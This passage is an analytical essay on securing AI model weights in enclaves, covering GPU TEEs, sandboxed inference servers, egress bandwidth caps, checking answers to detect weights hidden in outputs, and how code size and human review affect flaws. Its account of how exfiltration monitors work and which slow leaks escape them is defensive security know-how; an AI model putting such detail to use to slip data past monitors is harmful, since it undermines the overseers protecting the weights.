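Whether a small group could review such firmware depends mainly on its source code and size, which vendors would have to disclose. An ideal chip would have a few thousand lines of published firmware for isolation and encryption, with everything else outside the trusted part. Ascend-CC's firmware doesn't meet this ideal because it includes its own Linux kernel.

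### What the chips offer in late 2026

NVIDIA still uses two TEEs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a confidential Blackwell system combines a CVM on an Intel processor with a GPU in confidential mode. The driver and guest kernel therefore remain inside the trust boundary. *OTRO* (2026) lists Meta, Microsoft and Google among the companies building confidential inference on CPU and GPU TEEs.

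Chips with no TEE of their own offer less protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a builder can attach such a chip to a CPU TEE, for instance by letting only the TEE communicate with it. They warn that this "is not airtight", partly because the data travels to the chip unencrypted. The driver has to be trusted in this design too.

The research system Ascend-CC isn't the only design to exclude the host. Dhar and colleagues describe an earlier one for Graphcore's AI chips, but note that it needed extensive hardware changes and a special compiler, and didn't support interactive use of ordinary AI software. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a system for phones called TZ-LLM splits the AI chip's driver so that only a minimal part runs inside TrustZone.

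A lab that serves models on NVIDIA GPUs therefore still has to trust the driver. Thiergart and colleagues urge labs to press chip vendors for accelerator-controlled isolation while new chips are being designed, because such features take years to develop. They say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

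## The case for confining code that nobody has fully reviewed

As long as NVIDIA's driver stays in the guest, a few approvers can't read all the code that handles the weights. But a thief also needs a way to send the weights out, so supporters of confinement focus on restricting that. An inference server has to read the weights, but it only needs to send out the model's answers, and a separate, much smaller component can control what leaves.

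Engineers can build this control as a software sandbox inside the enclave, which restricts where the inference server can send data. They can also put a hardware limit outside the enclave, which restricts how much data can leave.

### A sandbox inside the enclave

Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, used a sandbox in Continuum, its platform for running AI models in CVMs. The company explains in its documentation that inference servers such as vLLM and Triton come from outside suppliers and change frequently, so attesting and regularly reviewing their code "would be impractical". In version 1.2, Edgeless Systems handles a request like this:

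1. A program on the user's side checks the service's attestation and encrypts the prompt.
2. An encryption proxy inside the CVM decrypts the prompt and passes it to the inference server.
3. The inference server runs inside gVisor, a sandbox that handles the server's system calls in its own kernel, which runs as an ordinary program. The sandbox also blocks network traffic.
4. The server runs the model on the GPU and hands the answer to the proxy, which encrypts it for the user.

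The server can therefore reach only the GPU and the proxy. Edgeless has kept this design in Privatemode, Continuum's successor. Bittner defends it with the same argument about frequent updates in *Apple Private Cloud Compute*, a post on the company's blog. According to its *Privatemode AI* repository, Edgeless now publishes the source code of every component it counts as part of the TCB, with a build process that outsiders can reproduce. The company doesn't say there whether the inference server is one of them.

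The sandbox saves approvers a lot of reading, because vLLM, Python, PyTorch and their packages no longer have to be free of flaws. But the Linux kernel, gVisor, the proxy, NVIDIA's kernel-mode drivers and the GPU's firmware all stay in the TCB. CUDA's user-mode driver probably does too, even if it runs inside the sandbox, because Gu and colleagues saw it call an encryption library to protect data sent to the GPU.

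Leaving the inference server out of attestation would also conflict with RAND's rule that only audited and signed code may handle the weights. As a middle option, a lab could approve the hash of a server that nobody has fully read. Attestation would then stop anyone from swapping in different code, and the sandbox would limit the damage from flaws in the approved code.

A sandbox protects users' data better than it protects weights. The proxy encrypts whatever the server gives it, without checking that it is a genuine answer. That is reasonable for returning a user's data only to that user, but someone stealing weights may be a user. Edgeless also offers Continuum for protecting weights, but Edgeless Systems' *AI model protection* still describes the sandbox as a way to stop the inference code from leaking user data. A lab worried about weights therefore also needs to limit how much data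 leaves through the answers.

### A hardware cap on outbound data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the enclave in a given time. It can protect model weights because they are much larger than most things worth stealing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits.

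Sending 1 TB takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s). The cap has to apply to the combined output of all servers holding the same weights, because a thousand servers allowed 1 Mbit/s each could send 1 Gbit/s between them.

Thiergart and colleagues require a cap of this kind in the SL5 draft and want hardware to enforce it, so that it holds even if nobody notices an attempted theft. Their Weight Enclaves sit inside a larger network with no outside connection, and the cap applies where data passes from an enclave into that network. Anything too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. They recognise that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

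They also say that the cap depends on the protected models being substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. A lab that can't meet this condition needs other controls. The draft doesn't recommend a number yet and lists the specific thresholds among its open questions. The attackers it describes may spend years on an operation, so 93 days looks too short. A lab would have to set the cap at about 0.085 Mbit/s for 1 TB to take three years to transfer.

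### How much legitimate output has to leave

Whether a lab can operate under such a cap depends on how much text its service produces. A token averages roughly four characters of English, or 32 bits uncompressed.

Suppose that a small internal service runs 50 requests at a time, each producing 50 tokens per second, and that a larger one runs 10,000 AI agents working on research, each at the same speed. For a public service, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) cites Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day, or about 1.5 million tokens per second. OpenAI's volume has probably grown a lot since.

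| Service | Tokens per second | Bits per token | Average output | Time to send 1 TB at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small internal service | 2,500 | 32 | 0.08 Mbit/s | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 research agents | 500,000 | 32 | 16 Mbit/s | 5.8 days |
| Large public service | 1.5 million | 32 | 49 Mbit/s | 1.9 days |
| Large public service, compressed | 1.5 million | 1 | 1.5 Mbit/s | 60 days |

The times assume that the cap equals the average output and that stolen data fills all of it. A real cap would have to be higher to allow for busy hours and for the addresses and other overhead in each message, which would shorten the times. But an attacker who used the whole capacity would leave no room for users' answers, and somebody would notice. Greenblatt expects that attackers could use only a small fraction of the capacity without visibly degrading the service.

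The small internal service easily meets the SL5 draft's condition, while the public service falls far short without compression. Agents complicate the internal case, because the draft is written for a lab that is close to automating its AI research. Under the draft, experiments run by AI models take place outside the Weight Enclaves, so the commands that agents issue have to cross the boundary. An internal service could therefore have nearly as much output as a public one.

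Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. A lab can remove "thinking tokens", the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, or combine results before sending them. It can also send only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside then carry out. If nine-tenths of the agents' tokens were thinking tokens, removing them would raise the time in the table from 5.8 days to 58 days.

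Greenblatt proposes compressing the answers with a second, weaker model whose theft would matter less:

1. The lab trains the weaker model to imitate the protected one, and keeps a copy on each side of the boundary.
2. For each token, the weaker model predicts what the protected model will write.
3. The enclave sends only the information needed to correct the predictions, so predictable tokens cost almost nothing.
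4. The copy outside uses the corrections to reconstruct the full text.

In a small experiment for the post, Fabien Roger used a smaller model to help compress the output of an open model to below 1 bit per token. The models always chose their most likely next token, whereas commercial services usually add some randomness, which makes the text harder to predict. Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits might be possible but called that optimistic, and Roger's results suggested that reaching it would take further measures, such as training the protected model to be more predictable.

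Greenblatt also gave an economic reason to expect the condition to hold for a lab's best model. If a model generated far more tokens than it was trained on, the lab would probably do better to spend more on training. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the number of tokens a model generates should be within an order of magnitude or two of its number of parameters.

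This reasoning was always loose, and Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic because labs had started to favour smaller models that generate more tokens. Many of the extra tokens are reasoning that users don't need to receive, so they weaken the argument less than they would if they all had to leave the datacentre. In the original post, Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the datacentre physically, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

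### Limits in use and checks on answers

In May 2025, Anthropic reported in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had put "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls around the systems that hold its model weights, and called them more experimental than its other measures. It expected to lower the bandwidth limits over time until stealing a model before anyone noticed became very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems. It also saw the controls as a step towards networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

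Anthropic did not publish the limits themselves. It designed these protections for less capable attackers than the SL5 draft assumes. State-sponsored groups that specifically target the company, and insiders working for a state, were out of scope. The SL5 draft lists security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic among its contributors, but that doesn't commit either company to the draft's requirements.

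Researchers have since worked on what to do when a service produces too much text for a cap alone. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a team that included an Anthropic employee, start from a public service that sends out about 1 TB a day. A cap set at that level would protect a 1 TB model for only about a day. They propose checking the answers on a separate trusted server:

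1. The inference server records the random seed that it should use to choose each token.
2. The trusted server runs the same prompt and answer through the same model, with the same seed.
3. It compares each token that the user received with the one the model should have produced.
4. Small rounding differences between GPUs cause some harmless mismatches, so the checker estimates how plausible each one is and flags those that rounding doesn't explain.

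On a model with 30 billion parameters, this left room to hide data in less than 0.5% of the information sent. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days.

The trusted server needs its own copy of the weights, so it adds another system to protect. But it can run on separate hardware and software, and it doesn't have to answer users quickly. When it checks an answer, it can also process all the tokens at once, which is typically 3 to 10 times as efficient as generating them one by one. A lab could therefore use a smaller, slower stack there than in its main service, which makes the trusted server a promising place for code that a few people can read.

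Checking every answer risks constant false alarms. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, who works at Anthropic, found at least one harmless mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model. Their monitor adds up weak evidence across many answers while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the service behaves as it did during calibration. It caught one kind of simulated attack after a median of 6 to 14 answers but missed some very slow leaks over 250 answers. The researchers conclude that monitoring can limit leakage through answers but can't eliminate it, because a server has to return something.

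### The sandbox and limiter as trusted parts

One objection to confinement is that it adds trusted components. If gVisor has a flaw that lets the inference server escape, or the limiter fails to count some of the traffic, the protection fails.

This is a more serious problem for the sandbox. gVisor has to imitate enough of Linux for vLLM to run, and the inference server also needs access to the GPU driver. A hardware limiter can be much simpler because it only has to count. MIRI, a research organisation focused on risks from advanced AI, describes similar limits on links between AI chips in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, and notes that they measure only the amount and rate of communication. A limiter therefore doesn't need to see decrypted weights or messages. In the discussion of the upload-limits post, Greenblatt imagines a very basic machine, perhaps without an operating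 system, as the only link between the inference servers and the internet. A small group could plausibly review all of such a device.

The limiter still has to cover every outbound network connection, including those used for logs, crash reports, performance measurements and backups, because an exempt connection would let data leave without a limit. Anthropic found that introducing limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks. A network limit can't stop a person from carrying a storage device out, so the lab also needs physical security.

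### Slow leaks and small secrets

A cap delays theft but does not prevent it. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks too fast for people to respond to, leaks over days or weeks that a security team could interrupt, and leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. A lab that sets its cap for the slow case is relying on its models becoming outdated before the theft is complete. It also needs a safety margin, because an attacker may be able to compress the weights before sending them.

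A bandwidth cap gives smaller secrets little protection. At 1 Mbit/s, a megabyte of source code can leave in 8 seconds, and a 32-byte encryption key in well under a millisecond. A lab that relies on a cap should therefore keep the key that decrypts the weights where the inference server can't read it, and treat the encrypted copies as sensitive too. RAND warns in a separate report that algorithmic insights, the research ideas that make models better or cheaper, can leak through low-bandwidth channels such as conversations. The SL5 draft lists such research among the assets to protect, so a lab still needs tight control over what its inference servers can read.

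### Users' messages and sabotage

A user's conversation may take up only a few kilobytes, so a cap on the volume of outgoing data does almost nothing for privacy. The sandbox helps more because it blocks the direct routes by which an inference server could send messages to someone else. Services like WhatsApp's and Apple's would gain much more from a sandbox than from a cap, while a lab protecting weights has more use for the cap.

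Sabotage doesn't require a large transfer either. A compromised inference server could return subtly wrong answers without sending more data than usual. This matters a lot for a lab whose models write research code. Thiergart and colleagues include protecting the integrity of models and outputs among their aims. Greenblatt adds that attackers who control a datacentre could use the model there without monitoring, though that is probably much less harmful than stealing the weights.

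Checking answers on a trusted server detects any output that the model wouldn't have produced, including output changed by an ordinary bug. It can't detect a model that gives harmful answers when it runs correctly. It also doesn't protect the weights from tampering unless the trusted server loads its copy from a separate source that the attacker can't change.

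## Does less code mean fewer exploitable flaws?

A hardware limiter is easier to trust than an inference server mainly because it is much smaller, and the argument for a small guest system is the same. Supporters of the standard stack doubt that size matters this much compared with testing.

The argument from size starts with defect density, the number of mistakes per thousand lines of code. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, cite one estimate of 6 on average and 0.5 to 1 at best, and another of 1 to 3. Only some defects help a thief, so the full calculation has four factors:

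usable flaws ≈ lines of code × defects per line × share the attacker can reach × share of those that expose the weights

Code size is only the first factor. The second, the density of flaws, depends on the programming language, how careful the programmers were, and how long people have used and tested the code. The last two factors depend on where the attacker is and what the code handles.

One usable flaw is also enough to steal the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that one defect in 100 is both reachable and able to expose them, and that defects occur independently. The kernel sizes below are the compiled line counts that Kuvaiskii and colleagues reported.

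| Kernel | Defects per 1,000 lines | Expected usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu's Linux kernel (2,048,000 lines) | 0.5 | 10.2 | Over 99.9% |
| The same kernel cut in half | 0.5 | 5.1 | 99.4% |
| Gramine-TDX (57,000 lines) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Gramine-TDX, less carefully written | 6 | 3.4 | 97% |

Halving the kernel barely lowers the chance that an exploitable flaw exists, although the attacker may need longer to find one. Making the kernel 36 times smaller lowers the chance a lot, but only if its programmers were as careful as those of the large kernel. A lab facing the attackers described in the SL5 draft, who could spend 100 person-years searching, should probably worry more about whether a flaw exists than about how many there are.

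### Linux flaws in a microkernel system

A microkernel does only the jobs that need full control of the processor, such as managing memory and passing messages between programs. Drivers, file systems and network code run outside it as separate programs with limited access. Linux keeps all of these in the kernel, so a flaw in any of them can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

Biggs and colleagues asked how much harm Linux's worst flaws would have done in a microkernel system. They took all 115 Linux flaws rated critical (at least 9 out of 10) in a public database as of late 2017. They imagined an operating system with all of Linux's functions, built on seL4, a microkernel of about 9,000 lines whose developers have proved its code correct, and a bug-free application running on that system that needed a network, storage and a display. Two of the researchers separately judged what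 each flaw would do to this application, assuming the worst case, and the third settled disagreements. The team could classify 112 of the flaws.

| Effect on the application | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 29% |
| None, but only because of the proof | 12 | 11% |
| Could lose a service, such as networking | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker could still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement over Linux | 5 | 4% |

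Someone who cares only about secrecy can add the first three rows, which total 57%. Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. I worry more about the judgements, because nobody had built the system being judged and Heiser helped develop seL4.

The result is also only partly about size. The imagined system has all of Linux's functions, so it might not have much less code overall. Most of its advantage comes from the barriers between its parts, so the study supports confinement about as much as it supports small stacks. Deleting a component can work better than isolating it. For example, one of the five flaws that the microkernel didn't help with was in a phone's touchscreen driver, which an enclave doesn't need.

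Neither approach helps much with the GPU driver, which the lab has to keep and which handles the weights.

### Flaws before and after removing code

Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues (2013), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring*, measured the effect of removing unneeded code from the Linux kernel. They ran Ubuntu 12.04 as a web server and as a workstation that shared files, and recorded which kernel functions each machine used. Their tool worked out which of Linux's more than 11,000 configuration options each machine needed, and they rebuilt its kernel with only those. They then counted the remaining lines of code, and the remaining functions that developers had once changed to fix a security flaw. They did both counts for the whole kernel and for the part that an unprivileged program could reach.

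| Reduction | Web server | Workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the whole kernel | 85% | 82% |
| Functions with past flaws in the whole kernel | 60% | 49% |
| Lines that an unprivileged program could reach | 82% | 78% |
| Functions with past flaws that such a program could reach | 57% | 47% |

Removing code removed flaws, but less than proportionally. On the web server, the remaining code had nearly four times as many functions with past flaws, per line of code, as the removed code.

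Kurmus and colleagues suspect that the records are biased because people use the core of the kernel more, and so audit it more and report more of its flaws. They cite earlier studies that found more bugs per line in drivers, many of them rarely used, than in the rest of Linux. If this explanation is right, the removed code contained many undiscovered flaws, and the table understates the benefit. Alternatively, the code every machine needs may be harder to write correctly, in which case line counts overstate the benefit. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because a function without a recorded flaw may be sound or just unexamined.

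The team also compared removal with isolation. Perfectly isolating every module that Linux can load separately would have left 390 functions with past flaws within reach of an unprivileged program, compared with 203 on the tailored web server. Isolating only the optional parts of a kernel therefore protects less than leaving most of them out, at least on a machine with a narrow job.

How much a builder can remove depends on how long the tool monitors the system first. Kurmus (2014) describes a later tool that blocks unused kernel functions on a running machine. Doubling its observation period could raise the reduction in attack surface from 30% to 80%.

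For AI software, the closest equivalent is *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, preprint 2022, journal article 2024). The team, two of whose members later built Negativa-ML, took 15 containers that used TensorFlow or PyTorch to train, tune or serve models. In each container they ran a workload, deleted every file the run hadn't opened, and checked which known flaws this removed.

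Deleting the files removed between 66% and 99% of the known flaws in each container. Across all 15 containers, the total fell by 76%, but the number of critical flaws fell only from 250 to 197, or 21%. (Several containers share a base image, so these totals count some flaws more than once.) Most of the critical flaws were therefore in files that the workload opened, although it may not have run the flawed code in them.

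The amount of deleted data was a poor guide to the number of flaws removed. One TensorFlow serving container shrank by 53% and lost 99% of its known flaws, while another TensorFlow container shrank by 76% and lost only 66%. In the serving container, a single package accounted for 462 of the 887 known flaws. That package contains header files for compiling programs on Linux, so most of the 462 were probably flaws in kernel code that wasn't in the container. Removing the package therefore shortened the scanner's report but probably did little to make the container safer.

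AI packages took up 53% to 97% of each container but had very few reported flaws. Zhang and colleagues asked whether these packages were more secure or whether people had examined them less.

NVIDIA's driver bulletins suggest that the number of known flaws depends heavily on how closely people examine the software. In May 2026, NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in its GPU drivers and related software, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. On 30 September it disclosed 114, including 98 in the display driver, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). The software surely didn't grow enough in four months to explain the increase. More likely, people searched harder, or NVIDIA saved up fixes for one release. Either way, a low count of known flaws is weak evidence that a component has few flaws.

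### Serious flaws in inference software since 2025

One of the most common flaws of 2025 spread through copied code. In 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo noticed that Meta's Llama Stack, software for running Llama models, accepted network messages without checking who had sent them and unpacked them with pickle, a Python tool that can run code hidden in the data. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* reports that they later found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve had the same flaw.

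Developers had borrowed code from one another, in some cases line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed code from both projects. vLLM, NVIDIA and Modular fixed the flaw in May and June 2025. When Oligo published its account, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

This weakens the argument that widely used projects check each other's work, since several teams read or copied the code and kept the flaw. A lab that plans to write its own engine faces the same risk, because its programmers may borrow from the same places. The flaw's severity scores are also a reason for caution about samples of "critical" flaws like the one that Biggs and colleagues used. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists two scores for the original flaw in Llama Stack, 6.3 and 9.3, and only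 the second would count as critical.

In February 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed a flaw that let users take over a server running a video model by submitting a video, even without logging in. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes the two errors that together made this possible. vLLM's error messages revealed memory addresses, and an image decoder from another project could corrupt memory.

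The worst driver flaw in NVIDIA's May bulletin was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* classes the attack as local, meaning the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. The September flaws included reads and writes outside permitted memory, more use-after-free errors, and faulty access controls. NVIDIA rated 63 of the 98 as high severity and the rest as medium. They affected firmware as well as the kernel-mode driver, and some were in the Windows version, which a Linux guest doesn't contain.

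Triton had flaws too. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) lists the affected versions, up to 26.06, but not the types of flaw. The table also includes the unsafe model files that Hess and colleagues found in WhatsApp's system.

| Date | Flaw | Reachable in an enclave that holds weights? | Would a smaller stack lack the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | WhatsApp's model server: weight files that can carry code | Only by someone who can change the approved files | Yes, if its file format holds only data |
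| 2025 | vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM: unsafe unpacking of messages | Yes, if the host can connect to the port, which is likelier when several machines run one model | Yes, without Python, but a multi-machine engine still needs messaging code |
| February 2026 | vLLM: leaked addresses and memory corruption in a decoder | Yes, by any user, if the service accepts video | Yes, if the service handles only text |
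| May and September 2026 | NVIDIA drivers: many memory errors | Mostly after taking over another program in the guest | No |
| September 2026 | Triton: type not stated | Unclear | Yes, if the lab uses a different server |

A smaller stack could have avoided most of these flaws, with the driver as the exception. But a lab could also have avoided the video flaw without writing new code, by running a text model on ordinary vLLM. The record is therefore clearer evidence for removing features than for replacing the stack.

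The driver flaws matter less to a thief who has taken over the inference server, because that program has the weights in memory. They matter more to a lab that relies on a sandbox, since a driver flaw could let the attacker break out of it. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, told administrators to first update machines that are shared or run untrusted software. An enclave that runs only approved programs fits neither description. But the bulletins' "local" label doesn't account for a hostile host, so they give little idea of which flaws the host of a CVM could trigger.

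### Small programs with serious flaws

Heiser (2026) says in *seL4* that a conventional kernel is typically about a thousand times the size of a microkernel. Yet three commercial systems built on microkernels, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, have had critical vulnerabilities. Heiser, a strong advocate of small kernels, concludes that microkernels greatly reduce the attack surface but don't eliminate it.

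The eight high-severity findings in WhatsApp's system also involved relatively little code, mainly for attestation, start-up and configuration. Even the smallest enclave needs this code, and a lab that builds its own stack has to write more of it. The findings show that a few mistakes in new code can undo the protection around millions of lines of old code. They don't prove that the new code has more flaws per line than Linux or CUDA, because the auditors looked mainly at the new code. An approver who only removed drivers would have missed nearly all of the eight flaws.

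Some small systems may have good records because of their programming language rather than their size. Researchers often write new systems in Rust, as they did for Asterinas, and those systems may also have more careful programmers and fewer attackers. Any of these factors could keep the number of known flaws low, even if size had little effect.

The effect of language could be at least as large as the effect of removing code. If memory errors cause 60–70% of the security flaws in a component written in C, as in the estimate that Peng and colleagues cite, rewriting it in a memory-safe language could prevent more than half of its flaws without making it any shorter. Kurmus and colleagues had to remove more than 80% of the kernel to get rid of 49–60% of the functions with past flaws. (The comparison flatters the rewrite, because new code brings new mistakes.)

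A memory-safe language would have prevented many of September's driver flaws, but it would not have made WhatsApp's phones reject old attestations. It also would not have prevented the unsafe unpacking of messages, because that code was already in Python, where ordinary code can't corrupt memory. In the video flaw, a server written mostly in Python passed a user's file to a decoder that could corrupt memory. A lab that rewrites its server in a safe language therefore has to check which older libraries the new server still calls.

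### How far size is a guide, and how to find out more

Size is a fairly good guide to how much work it takes to review and maintain a program. Reviewers can read a small program in less time, and the saving is even greater for a machine-checked proof. *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (microkerneldude, 2018) reports that the original proof of seL4 took about 12 person-years and that proof effort grows with the square of the code's size. By that rule, a program ten times as large would take a hundred times the work to prove. A smaller image also needs fewer urgent updates. If it has no video decoder, for example, the approvers don't have to rebuild and re-approve it when someone finds a flaw in one.

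Code size is a useful guide to exploitable flaws mainly when comparing a program with a reduced version of itself. Removing features from Linux reduces the number of flaws an attacker can reach, though by a smaller proportion than it reduces the line count. Comparing a new 50,000-line engine with vLLM is much harder, because the two differ in language, age, testing and the number of people who have attacked them. An approver also can't determine from size alone whether any exploitable flaws remain.

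If NVIDIA stated in its bulletins whether a remote user or a hostile host could trigger each flaw in a confidential guest, a lab could count the flaws in two years of bulletins that would have exposed its weights. It could then repeat the count for a stripped image to see how many of those flaws no longer applied. Both counts would include only flaws that somebody had found and reported.

A controlled search would deal with that bias. A lab could give equally skilled teams the same time and tools to steal dummy weights from three enclaves, all serving the same model on the same GPU:

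- one with the standard stack;
- one with the standard stack and every unneeded feature removed;
- one with a small new engine.

The time to the first successful theft would be more informative than the number of bugs, since a thief needs only one. Adding a second small engine written in a different language would help separate the effect of size from the effect of language. The lab should repeat the test with several teams, because one lucky discovery could decide a single trial. If the stripped standard stack lasted as long as the new engine, the lab would have little security reason to write the engine, except to give its reviewers less to read.

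## How much can a small group read, and would it notice a planted flaw?

In the vLLM run that Zhang and Ali-Eldin measured, the server loaded about 873,000 compiled functions. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take 145,500 hours, or about 81 person-years of 1,800 hours. The run used only 7% of the functions, and reading those would take about 5.7 person-years. Five people reading full-time could finish that 7% in just over a year and the full set in about 16 years.

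These figures are rough. Ten minutes per function is a guess, and at two minutes the full set would take 16 person-years instead of 81. The count of compiled functions overstates the amount of source code, but it leaves out the guest kernel, the GPU kernels, the firmware and all the Python code. For NVIDIA's closed libraries, the reviewers would have only machine code and would probably need far longer than ten minutes per function. The estimate of 5.7 person-years is also too low unless somebody deletes the unused 93%.

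A single component can be easier to review. PyTorch's main GPU library has about 78,000 functions, but the run used about 5,500, which one person could read in about half a year.

For open code, lines are a better unit than functions. A common recommendation is to inspect no more than about 200 lines an hour. It comes from formal inspection, a practice that grew out of Michael Fagan's work at IBM in the 1970s, in which reviewers go through code together in a structured meeting. The table applies that speed to systems from earlier sections. The last column assumes five people each spend half their working hours reading, since few people can concentrate on code all day, and that two of the five read each line.

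| Code | Lines | Hours for one reader | Time for the group of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gramine-TDX | 57,000 | 285 | 7 weeks |
| Honeycomb's trusted code | 82,000 | 410 | 9 weeks |
| Linux kernel for Firecracker | 1,067,000 | 5,335 | 2.4 years |
| Ubuntu's Linux kernel | 2,048,000 | 10,240 | 4.6 years |

A group of this size could therefore read a purpose-built kernel in about two months. More than two dozen new versions of Linux would come out before the same group finished reading Ubuntu's kernel.

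Keeping up with changes can take longer than the first reading. At ten minutes per change, the 18,765 changes in Linux 7.3 would take about 3,100 hours. With a new version every nine weeks, that is full-time work for ten people. Most of the changes don't affect an enclave's image. If only one in 20 did, one person could read those in half their working time, once somebody had picked them out. But ten minutes is short for a bug fix. A commenter on the LWN article *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) pointed out that to verify a fix properly, a reviewer has to repeat its author's analysis.

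### Experiments on security review

Someone can read a line of code without noticing what is wrong with it. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a 160-line change that let users register for a web service. The researchers had planted two well-known kinds of flaw in it. One wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred. The other protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

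The researchers gave the first group no instructions about security and asked the other three to look for security problems. Two of those three also got a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, some of which didn't apply to the change, and the other had seven, all of which applied.

| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
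| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Asking people to look for security problems made a large difference, and the checklists had no significant further effect. The share who found the use of MD5 roughly tripled when people were asked. Braz and colleagues also report that the request multiplied the likelihood of finding a flaw by eight, a figure that is a ratio of odds rather than of probabilities.

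More than half of the reviewers who were looking for security problems missed the logged password, though the change was short enough to read in an hour. Reviewers were more likely to find it if they spent longer on the review and less likely if they had longer interruptions. Years of professional experience had no significant effect. Many of those who missed a flaw said they had overlooked the code or lacked the necessary knowledge. Others had made a wrong assumption about the rest of the system.

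Braz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which many developers missed a common, easily detectable vulnerability, but a substantial share of them found it once the researchers told them it was there. Approvers won't have that help, because they won't know whether there is anything to find. A vague prompt may not help much. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* describes an experiment in which researchers primed 124 freelance developers to see themselves in one of three roles before reviewing code. The priming had no significant effect, and the developers' attention to security was intermittent.

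Adding reviewers should help, but it may take quite a few. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which makes extra work for whoever has to check the reports. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites a warning that manual review can be impractical because several people may have to inspect the same code to find one vulnerability.

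Approvers of enclave images would presumably be specialists, and they would know to look for security flaws. Braz and colleagues tried their task on two security engineers beforehand, and each found both flaws. That's encouraging, but two people are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the flaws were familiar and not hidden. Approvers of a GPU stack would have to find subtler mistakes in C and C++. Reviewers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, have tended to miss buffer overflows and other problems typical of those languages.

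### Code written to deceive reviewers

The researchers in these experiments chose typical flaws and made no special effort to hide them. The Underhanded C Contest, which began in 2005, instead asked programmers for short C programs that look innocent to a reviewer but secretly misbehave. In the 2015 contest, entrants had to sabotage a program that checks whether an object in a disarmament inspection is a real nuclear warhead. Winning entries have been short enough to read in a few minutes, so a small codebase isn't safe from sabotage just because people can read all of it. The contest doesn't show how often reviewers would be fooled in practice, since its judges knew that every entry contained a trick.

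In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent patches to Linux developers under false names to see whether the developers would accept fixes that introduced new flaws. The researchers had not asked for consent, and they withdrew the resulting paper after kernel developers and other researchers objected. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated, and its report appears in full in Lu (2021), *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, a reply from one of the researchers.

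The board identified five patches. Reviewers examined three invalid ones and rejected them all. They accepted a fourth, but it turned out to be a valid fix, because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break. The researchers described the fifth as an honest fix sent from the wrong account. Linux developers ignored it because they had already worked out that the sender, "James Bond", was not using a real name. (In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university counted four patches and said that none had got past review, which doesn't fit the board's account of the valid one.)

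Three rejections out of three are weak evidence for the board's conclusion that the review process had worked as intended. Reviewers who missed half of all such patches would still catch three in a row one time in eight. The researchers also weren't very skilled at planting flaws, since one of their attempts accidentally improved Linux.

The board's re-examination of older work is more informative. Developers rechecked 435 commits linked to the university, nearly all submitted in good faith. They judged 349 correct and found 39 that still needed fixing. Other developers had already fixed another 25. Reviewers had therefore let through about 64 faulty changes, or 15% of the total, most of them honest mistakes.

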